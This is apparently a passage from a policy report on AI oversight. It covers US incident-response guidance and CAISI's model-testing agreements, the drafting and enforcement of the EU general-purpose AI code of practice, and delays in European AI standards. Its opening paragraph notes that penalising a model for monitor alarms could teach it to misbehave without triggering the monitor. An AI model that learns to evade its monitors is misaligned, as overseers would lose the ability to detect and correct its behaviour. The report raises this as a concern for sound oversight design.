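Some of the advice is specific to AI. The agencies want investigators to cross-check findings with models from outside the family that caused the incident, presumably because models in the same family might share the same faults. They also recommend "training-safe recovery", which means that fixing a model's misbehaviour during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect. For example, penalising a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm might teach it to misbehave without triggering the monitor.

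Near-miss reports could reduce lag considerably. Officials would learn what agents are starting to be able to do before anyone outside the company is hurt, information that would otherwise stay with the developer. Risk assessments done before training runs would contain even more forward-looking information, but the agencies recommend sharing incidents and near-misses, so a company can keep an assessment to itself if the run goes smoothly.

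The main gap is the lack of a common scale for severity. How far some of the practices apply depends on how serious an incident is, but the agencies left the scale for future work and tell organisations to set their own criteria in the meantime. One developer could therefore rate an incident as serious when another would not, and the differences officials see between their reports would reflect the companies' thresholds as much as their models.

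Developers also had a chance to influence the text. Members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST consortium, gave feedback on it, and NIST planned for the group to include organisations that build and test highly capable agents. Nobody has shown that their comments weakened the text, and its recommendations to bring in outside auditors, preserve evidence and notify victims don't look like ones the industry would ask for. But the whole text is voluntary, so a company can praise a recommendation without following it.

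Frances Green, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, nevertheless argues in the National Law Review that the practices will probably become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used AI reasonably. She expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If she is right, a company that ignored the practices could have to explain why in court. According to MeriTalk, NIST is also considering a wider revision of its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction.

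### Late access, small budgets and unsettled tests

Developers make the most important decision, which is whether to hand over a model. A company can decline, offer a limited version or leave the arrangement, and the institute can do little except complain. Refusing carries some risk, since an agency that buys software might wonder why the company refused. But this pressure works best on companies that want government contracts, and only if officials are willing to use it.

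Results also come late. Testers need a model that is close to finished, and by then the developer has announced dates, reserved computing power and perhaps promised the model to customers. A finding that arrives in the last week can still lead to a better filter, but it is much less likely to lead to a change to the model itself. Access to versions saved partway through training would help, though the results would be harder to interpret because the model would still be changing. The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 allows for access up to 30 days before wider release but sets no minimum.

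With a budget of $10 million a year, CAISSI can run short tests on many models or careful tests on a few. The centre is also meant to use that money to serve as the industry's main contact in government, do research and develop best practices.

Even a richer institute would lack settled testing methods. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Earlier tests checked whether the final booking was correct, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. A tester therefore has to examine every step, which takes far more work than marking an answer right or wrong. The tester also needs the full record of what the agent did, and when tests are run inside a company, only the company has that record.

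### People who move between laboratories and institutes

Staff who move between developers and government institutes bring information that no agreement covers. A researcher who leaves a developer for an institute knows which internal tests the company's engineers trust and what kinds of failure those tests tend to miss. Confidentiality duties will stop the researcher from describing the next model, but not from sharing general experience that a small institute could hardly get any other way. Developers also benefit when they hire officials, who know how the government tests and could help their new employer prepare.

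The same people may own shares in their old company or hope to return to it. They may also have absorbed its view of which risks deserve attention, which, unlike a shareholding, would not appear on a disclosure form. The revolving door came up in only a few of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, but they conducted those in early 2024, before the US institute had any testing agreements.

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and was out after four days. Khanna wrote that many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the government had earlier labelled the company a supply chain risk because it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Selling shares and staying out of decisions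 about a former employer can deal with a financial conflict, but neither helps if the appointing government distrusts the employer. Other qualified people in the laboratories may now hesitate to apply.

Besides engineers, officials with ties to the industry have included two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led AI policy in the White House when Trump's second term began. Both stepped down in 2026, though Sacks went on to serve on the president's technology advisory council.

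### The halt in publishing

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI. Khanna's letter also mentions reports that the White House had pushed Fall out, and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements from public view.

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. According to Gizmodo's account of that story, officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a fair reason to withhold some details, since a precise description of a model's dangerous skills can help an attacker choose which model to use. It is a weaker reason to withhold everything, because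 an institute could publish its methods and general findings without those details.

Budd asked for the reports to resume on June 30. He argued that open findings help companies and researchers outside government build better tests. One of the two recipients of his letter was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whom the Journal had named among the officials behind the halt.

During the pause, CAISI still published the Kimi K3 assessment in July and the incident practices in October. It has therefore continued to write guidance, but has largely stopped publishing the evidence about particular models that would let others judge that guidance. Khanna complained in August that even its evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the Action Plan had specifically asked it to cover.

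### Closer to the White House

By November CAISI still had no permanent head. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, objected that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

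There are also reasonable arguments for CAISI being close to the president. Some people told the Associated Press that this could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI has no power to compel a developer and a very small budget, whereas the White House can tell other agencies to act on a test result and can call a chief executive directly. If a test ever revealed something alarming, the White House would end up making the decision anyway, and it would be better for the people who ran the test to take part.

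Whether the arrangement does harm probably depends more on how much CAISSI publishes than on whom it reports to. If it published its results, outsiders could notice when a finding had been softened, so it would be safer for the centre to work closely with politicians. While it publishes little, everyone has to take its independence on trust, and an informal arrangement leaves few records to examine later.

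None of this proves capture. No one has shown that a finding was altered, and the reported orders came from officials. In the week before the halt became known, OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened. It may have done so because one friendly federal tester could be easier to deal with than many state regulators, but a company trying to keep the government uninformed would be unlikely to ask for more testing.

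The administration has also encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. On December 3, 2026, its AI task force met with six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, had already asked what role government testing would have if companies set up their own evaluations. It would still have a role, in part because CAISSI can test several developers' models in the same way and compare them, while an auditor hired by one company sees that company's models and usually can't ask classified questions.

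## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The American and British institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, whereas the European Union has given itself legal powers. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and further duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Companies with such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack.

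A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out these duties until European technical standards are ready. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must choose their own methods and show that these are equally effective, as Nemitz and Oueslati explain in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Ten months of drafting

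In September 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The experts chaired four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, and together wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk.

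The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the work. Official accounts put the number of participants at about 1,000. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical report from April 2025, more than 1,000 stakeholders expressed interest and the office approved nearly 400 organisations.

Drafts of the code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a March 30 deadline for participants' comments. The Act's deadline for the code was May 2, but the chairs finished on July 10, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

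That is still fast for such a detailed document. A quick timetable reduces lag, but it also favours organisations with the most staff. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) reports that some participants praised the open process but found its pace and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. A large company can assign a policy team to a text that arrives without warning, but many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process.

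### Separate workshops for the companies

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote its report with LobbyControl, another group that campaigns against corporate influence on politics. They used companies' confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Their main charge was that developers had far better access to the chairs than anyone else.

The chairs held dedicated workshops for model providers, the Act's term for companies that put models on the market. Fifteen US companies were on the reported invitation list, making up nearly half of it. Other participants attended working-group meetings and crowded plenaries, where they could not unmute themselves. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Sources told the two groups that the organisers had promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not do so.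 Civil society organisations had one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

In a June 2025 opinion piece, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, wrote that leading US companies had also met bilaterally with the Commission and received exclusive access to the latest text.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The chairs do not appear to have responded publicly to the accusation. Their opening statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the final text, describes several rounds of drafting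 with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, as well as difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

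The drafters needed the companies' experience of testing, which was a good reason to hold some workshops of this kind. But it doesn't justify keeping the minutes from everyone else. It is also a weaker reason to discuss copyright in private, because authors and publishers also had relevant knowledge, and their interests conflicted with the companies'.

The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the AI Office. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) reported that one of them, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A biased summary could distort what the chairs learned, but nobody has produced an example. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public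 management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

### What changed from draft to draft

The campaigners' best evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft had one list of systemic risks that providers had to assess, including large-scale illegal discrimination, and another of additional risks that they could consider. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical wording, that discrimination belonged on the second list, and the chairs moved it there in the third draft. Under that draft, a provider had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

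The final text names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination is not one of them, so Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had asked for. But signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, and non-discrimination is among the examples the code requires them to draw on. A company can still conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, but it must go through this process and describe it to the AI Office.

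The copyright measures changed in a similar way at first. Earlier drafts asked for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that a provider obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced due diligence with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. A prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model likewise became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

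The final version, which came out after Corporate Europe Observatory's report, tightened some of this again. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that providers must now use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop models from reproducing protected training content. The third draft had exempted open-source models from the rule on banning infringing uses, but the final text requires their developers to at least alert users to the prohibition. Not all the changes favored the companies, though rights holders had wanted much more.

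### Forecasts, plans and reports

The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to forecast capabilities, which the US reporting rule did not. Each signatory must write a safety framework that sets measurable "systemic risk tiers" for the four named risks, defined by what a model can do. The framework must include at least one tier that the signatory's model has not reached. For each risk, the signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

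The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may use surveys or forecasts produced with other companies. It must also make its best efforts to collect relevant information from models already on the market.

| Document | What it says about the future | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | When a model will probably pass the highest tier reached so far | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
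| Model Report: plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ, and what new safeguards it plans | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the office accepts an interim report |
| Model Report: technical changes | New scaling laws (relationships between, for example, computing power and performance), designs or training methods that change the risks | By release, including in an interim report |
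| Updated Model Report | The same subjects, brought up to date | At least every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions |

Companies must also review the framework at least once a year, considering how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. They must send the AI Office any updated framework, but the code does not clearly require them to send the review itself.

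Suppose a developer has four tiers for cyberattacks and its best model has reached the second. In January the developer approves a framework that puts the chance of passing the second tier by October at 70 per cent. The AI Office reads the framework within about a week. In March the developer releases a model that is still at the second tier, with a report that describes plans to train its successor to work alone for longer. The report comes too late to influence the March model, but it gives the office up to six months' notice of what may follow. If the successor passes the third tier in August, the office can also see that the January forecast was too cautious and take that into account when it reads the developer's next forecast.

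This improves on the proposed American rule. It also makes forecasts somewhat easier to check, because companies must write them down in advance, along with the assumptions behind them.

The forecasts' usefulness will depend on the tiers, which each company defines for itself. If the gap between two tiers is wide, a model can become much more dangerous without reaching the next one. Companies' tiers may also be hard to compare, so the AI Office cannot just compare their estimates to find out when the industry as a whole will reach a given capability. Joint forecasts might help, but they could also hide which company expects to reach it first.

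Under the code, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change. Without that assurance, companies would probably say as little as possible. But the assurance makes it harder to penalise a company for a plan that was never serious, or for an estimate so broad that it could hardly be wrong.

Internal deployment is another gap. In their frameworks, signatories must take into account models they are developing or using, and they must run lighter tests throughout a model's life. But a full Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market, so a developer could use a powerful model for its own research for months before submitting one. The report would then have to describe how the company had used the model to build or evaluate other models.

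Companies report serious incidents on a faster timetable, without waiting for the next report. A company has two days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It should also report patterns connected to the incident, including data on near misses. Officials can learn about a new capability quickly from these reports, but only after it has caused harm.

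The drafters tried to keep the code from going out of date by requiring "state of the art" methods instead of naming particular tests. As better evaluations appear, signatories have to adopt them without waiting for a new edition. The code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, and "state of the art" as research and practice that go beyond best practice. Unless the AI Office knows the research well enough to tell a company that an accepted method is no longer good enough, the methods companies already accept will become the standard.

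Few other standards writers will see the companies' forecasts. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework, but they publish only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The chapter has no procedure for passing the forecasts to technical committees.

### Applying the capture test

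Carpenter and Moss's test starts with a defensible account of the public interest. Critics can base theirs on the AI Act, which is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety. They can argue that moving discrimination to a weaker list departed from that purpose. But the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and far less capable software can also discriminate on a large scale. The chairs could therefore have had a legal reason for the change, whatever Google and Microsoft wanted.

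Energy use may be a clearer gap between the code and the law. The Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, while the code seems to exempt them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament complained, and the Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions, opened an inquiry on February 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. The Commission had told the complainant that it could only judge the code as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If that is right, a provision that falls short of the law could remain in an otherwise adequate code. Nobody has shown who asked for the exemption.

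The second step is to show that policy moved towards the industry's interest, as it clearly did on discrimination and copyright between the second and third drafts. But a draft is a poor measure of the public interest, since its writers may have expected to soften it. The final safety chapter moved against the industry's interest when compared with companies' earlier practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it "goes far beyond current industry practices".

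AI companies are unlikely to have asked for some of the code's provisions. Unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

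The companies objected that the drafts were too demanding. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and said it threatened AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft said the requirements went beyond the Act. Companies may say this about any rule they dislike, but their objections count against the idea that they wrote the code themselves.

The third step requires a critic to show intent and a plausible effect. On discrimination, the lobby papers establish intent better than most capture studies can, because they record a specific request. The chairs then made the requested change, but evidence of why they did so is missing. The provider workshop minutes, or the chairs' notes on the comments they received, might provide it.

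Companies also had influence over the code because they could refuse to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would look like a failure if the main developers refused. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that treating signatures as the measure of success let companies use refusal as a threat. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. The Commission could have weakened this threat, because it can adopt an implementing act that gives a code general validity in the EU whether or not companies sign.

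Other pressures make it harder to isolate the industry's influence. The US government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code. Fortune (2025) reported that European lawmakers who had helped shape the Act worried that both company lobbying and the Trump administration would lead to weaker rules. By then the Commission had adopted a programme of deregulation and competitiveness. Any of these pressures could have encouraged the chairs to soften a draft.

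The discrimination and copyright changes could be examples of what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. The published evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and it doesn't support the broader claim that industry captured the safety chapter.

### The Act's own channels

The Act also gives the Commission ways to obtain information that apply whether or not a company has signed the code.

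| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 51 | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having systemic risk unless the provider shows otherwise. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, which needs no new legislation but which Parliament or the member states can block. |
| 52 | A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. |
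| 90 | A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects poses a concrete risk across the EU or qualifies as having systemic risk. |
| 91 | The Commission can request documents and information from a provider. |
| 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. |

The notification duty resembles the American plan for reporting training runs, but its threshold is ten times lower and it has no quarterly cycle. Since developers plan a run's computing power in advance, the notice will often be due well before training ends. Under the code, signatories must approve their framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release.

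The Act does not require companies to forecast capabilities, so the timeline estimates and six-month plans come from the code. A company that does not sign the code can argue that it complies with the Act by other means and does not have to give the AI Office a forecast. The Commission could still ask the company questions under Article 91, but it would have to tie them to the company's duties under the Act.

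The threshold could also bring in more models than the AI Office can handle. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming that only five to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. In their July 2025 statement, they warned that 10^25 operations might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold, and to give companies a quick way to show that a model above it was not at the frontier.

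The Future of Life Institute had the opposite worry, that the American threshold would miss capable models. Both problems can occur together, because cheaper computing power puts ordinary models above the threshold while more efficient training keeps some capable ones below it. Article 51 lets the Commission adjust the rule faster than a legislature could, provided its staff notice these problems in time.

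### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It then gained the power to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

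Enforcement starts a year later still, in August 2027, for models already on the market when the duties began (IDPC, *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The chairs had given OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the safety chapter was for. All three were on sale in July 2025, so the later date applies to them. The code was written quickly, but the Commission cannot enforce the duties for these models until about three years after drafting began.

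The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, 2026, and describes two sets. One asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. By October the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48. The two accounts leave it unclear how many companies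 received the safety questions, and the Commission has not named them.

Accounts also differ on how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. But Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went out on August 24 under the title "Simple request for information". For certain AI systems, as distinct from the models behind them, companies need not answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine them for a misleading reply. The reported questions concerned existing safeguards and documents, and there is no sign yet that the office has used its powers to ask what developers expect to build.

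Two newer channels could help the office check what companies say. Engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge can use a whistleblower tool to make reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The chairs had asked for such a channel. An employee could use it to report that the company's internal forecasts were quite different from the ones it had submitted. Businesses that build products on another company's model can also complain if they suspect that the company has broken the rules.

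A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, cited the panel's advice in October when she defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI.

The Commission does not appear to have revised the code since its publication. The chairs had recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They asked for a separate foresight unit because AI Office staff were busy with urgent deadlines and it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier and work out what it meant for the office. Companies' forecasts will do little to reduce lag if nobody at the office has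 time to study them.

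## European technical standards and the arithmetic of delay

The code of practice took ten months to write. For the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, the EU relied instead on its established standards bodies. The Commission asked them for technical standards in May 2023, and the first one gained legal effect on October 14, 2026, almost three and a half years later.

A high-risk system is an AI application that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. These standards are therefore not chiefly about frontier models, though a hiring tool built on a frontier model has to meet the high-risk rules. Mistral, which develops general-purpose models, was among the 23 European organisations that Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*,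 interviewed about the drafts. The standards are relevant here mainly because the EU usually adds technical detail to its laws this way, and their dates show how long that takes.

### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Since 1985 the EU has tended to put only "essential requirements" into its product laws and leave the details to such standards, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in a reply. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, companies that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat them as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

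Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the company to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. The company could write its own procedures and argue that they are good enough. Or it could follow EN 18286, the standard that took effect in October, and authorities would presume that it met Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It would still have to show separately that it met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

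Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but the presumption of conformity is valuable enough that many companies will treat the standard as law. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the Commission must closely monitor how the standards bodies write them.

### From request to citation

The procedure has five main steps, and EN 18286 has now been through all of them.

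1. The Commission sends a request to the standards bodies. It did this for AI in May 2023, before the Act was final, and sent an amended request in 2025.
2. A committee drafts the standard. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, had set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI in June 2021. The national bodies appoint its experts.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. For EN 18286 this ran from October 30, 2025 to January 22, 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Participating countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment too.
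4. The national bodies hold a formal vote. It closed on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it. CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12 and the citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

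Even after that, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

None of these steps requires a company to disclose test results or plans. The committee learns what its experts choose to tell it, so a frontier developer with an employee on it can decide how much to share. When the European Commission wrote its reply, seven of its officials had registered as observers. They explain the law to the experts and comment on drafts, but they do not write the drafts and have no vote.

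### How late standards delayed the law

The high-risk duties were generally due to apply from August 2, 2026. By October 2025 it was clear that the standards would not be ready by then. CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, including a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new target of the last quarter of 2026, which was still too late for the August date.

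In July 2026 the European Parliament and the member states postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The legislators' reasons included late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Without the postponement, the general date would have passed about ten weeks before any standard offered a presumption of conformity.

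The Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates are probably wiser. If the duties began only when the standards were ready, any company that disliked the duties would have a reason to prolong the drafting, and some of those companies have experts on the committee. Nobody has shown that a company deliberately slowed JTC 21, but the duties have already been postponed once because the standards were late.

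The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin generally must meet them only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply.

EN 18286 appears to be the only standard for the Act that the Commission had cited by early December 2026. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are meant to follow. The Commission cited EN 18286 eleven and a half months after its enquiry began. At that pace, a draft that entered enquiry in January 2027 would gain legal effect in December 2027, just as the first duties begin.

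### How much a capability grows in the meantime

If a capability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in L months. Here, L is the number of months between when drafters settle a standard's text and when the standard takes effect.

Two values of D are in common use. Both are doubling times for the "time horizon" measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes 50 per cent of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that this doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a more recent figure of 4.2 months, for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80 per cent of the time.

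| Interval | L in months | Growth at D = 7 | Growth at D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the EN 18286 enquiry to citation | about 12 | 3 times | 8 times |
| A two-year delay | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
| The Commission's request to the first citation | 41 | 58 times | about 1,200 times |

The two-year row is close to a real case. The enquiry on EN 18286 opened 25 months before the first high-risk duties will apply.

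Suppose a committee wants extra safeguards for exceptional models. The best models can currently do two-hour tasks, so it sets the threshold at four hours. The best models reach that threshold after one doubling, which takes four to seven months, perhaps before the committee votes. After two years, they can do tasks of about 22 hours at the slower rate and 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, at the faster one. By then the threshold no longer distinguishes exceptional models from ordinary ones, and a safeguard tested only against agents that could do two-hour tasks would probably be too weak.

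These numbers are uncertain. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was a doubling every 89 days, which would raise the two-year factor to almost 300. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can complete programming tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. There is also no reason to expect the accuracy of a medical device or the fairness of a hiring tool to change at the same rate. The formula is therefore more relevant to standards for frontier models than to the ones JTC 21 is writing.

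A committee that expects a doubling every seven months can multiply its threshold by 11 so that the number is right on the day it applies. If the true doubling time is four months, the threshold will be too low by a factor of about six, compared with 64 if the committee had used no forecast. So a developer's forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. But if progress stopped, a threshold 11 times higher would exempt models that it should cover, and a developer that wanted to be exempt would have a reason to forecast rapid growth.

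### Why procedures age more slowly than numbers

A standard can avoid much of this problem by prescribing a procedure instead of a number. The committee in the example could require every developer to measure its model's time horizon before release, compare it with the horizon at the last safeguard tests, and repeat those tests if the horizon has doubled. That rule works equally well whether the horizon is two hours or 128. EN 18286 is a standard of this general kind, since it covers how a company manages and documents its work on AI systems.

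The researchers O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, wanted some standards for advanced AI to apply to organisations and their processes. Companies would have to make extensive good-faith efforts to find and fix safety problems, and could not assume a system was safe just because they had completed a checklist.

Procedures also go out of date, but more slowly. A rule that staff must read an agent's logs stops working when agents produce more logs than anyone can read. Procedures are also harder to enforce, since a company can hold every required meeting and learn nothing from them. The Commission's criteria for reviewing standards reflect this concern. They call for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and give preference to requirements on the product over requirements on the company's competence or resources. These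 conditions are sensible for a text that will give companies a legal presumption, but they favour the kind of detail that goes out of date soonest.

A commenter on the forum post, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, said that standards mostly spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else, so they rarely influence the leaders. If that is right, even a standard finished on time would affect the many companies that build on frontier models more than the few that train them.

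### Who writes the drafts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which had criticised the drafting of the code of practice, also complained to the Ombudsman about JTC 21. It called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The European Commission disputed this in its reply, citing a questionnaire sent out by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

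Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. The Commission gave no response rate and did not explain who counts as independent, which could matter a lot if the category includes consultants with corporate clients. It also holds no official statistics, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In a headcount, someone who attends twice a year also counts the same as someone who drafts full time.

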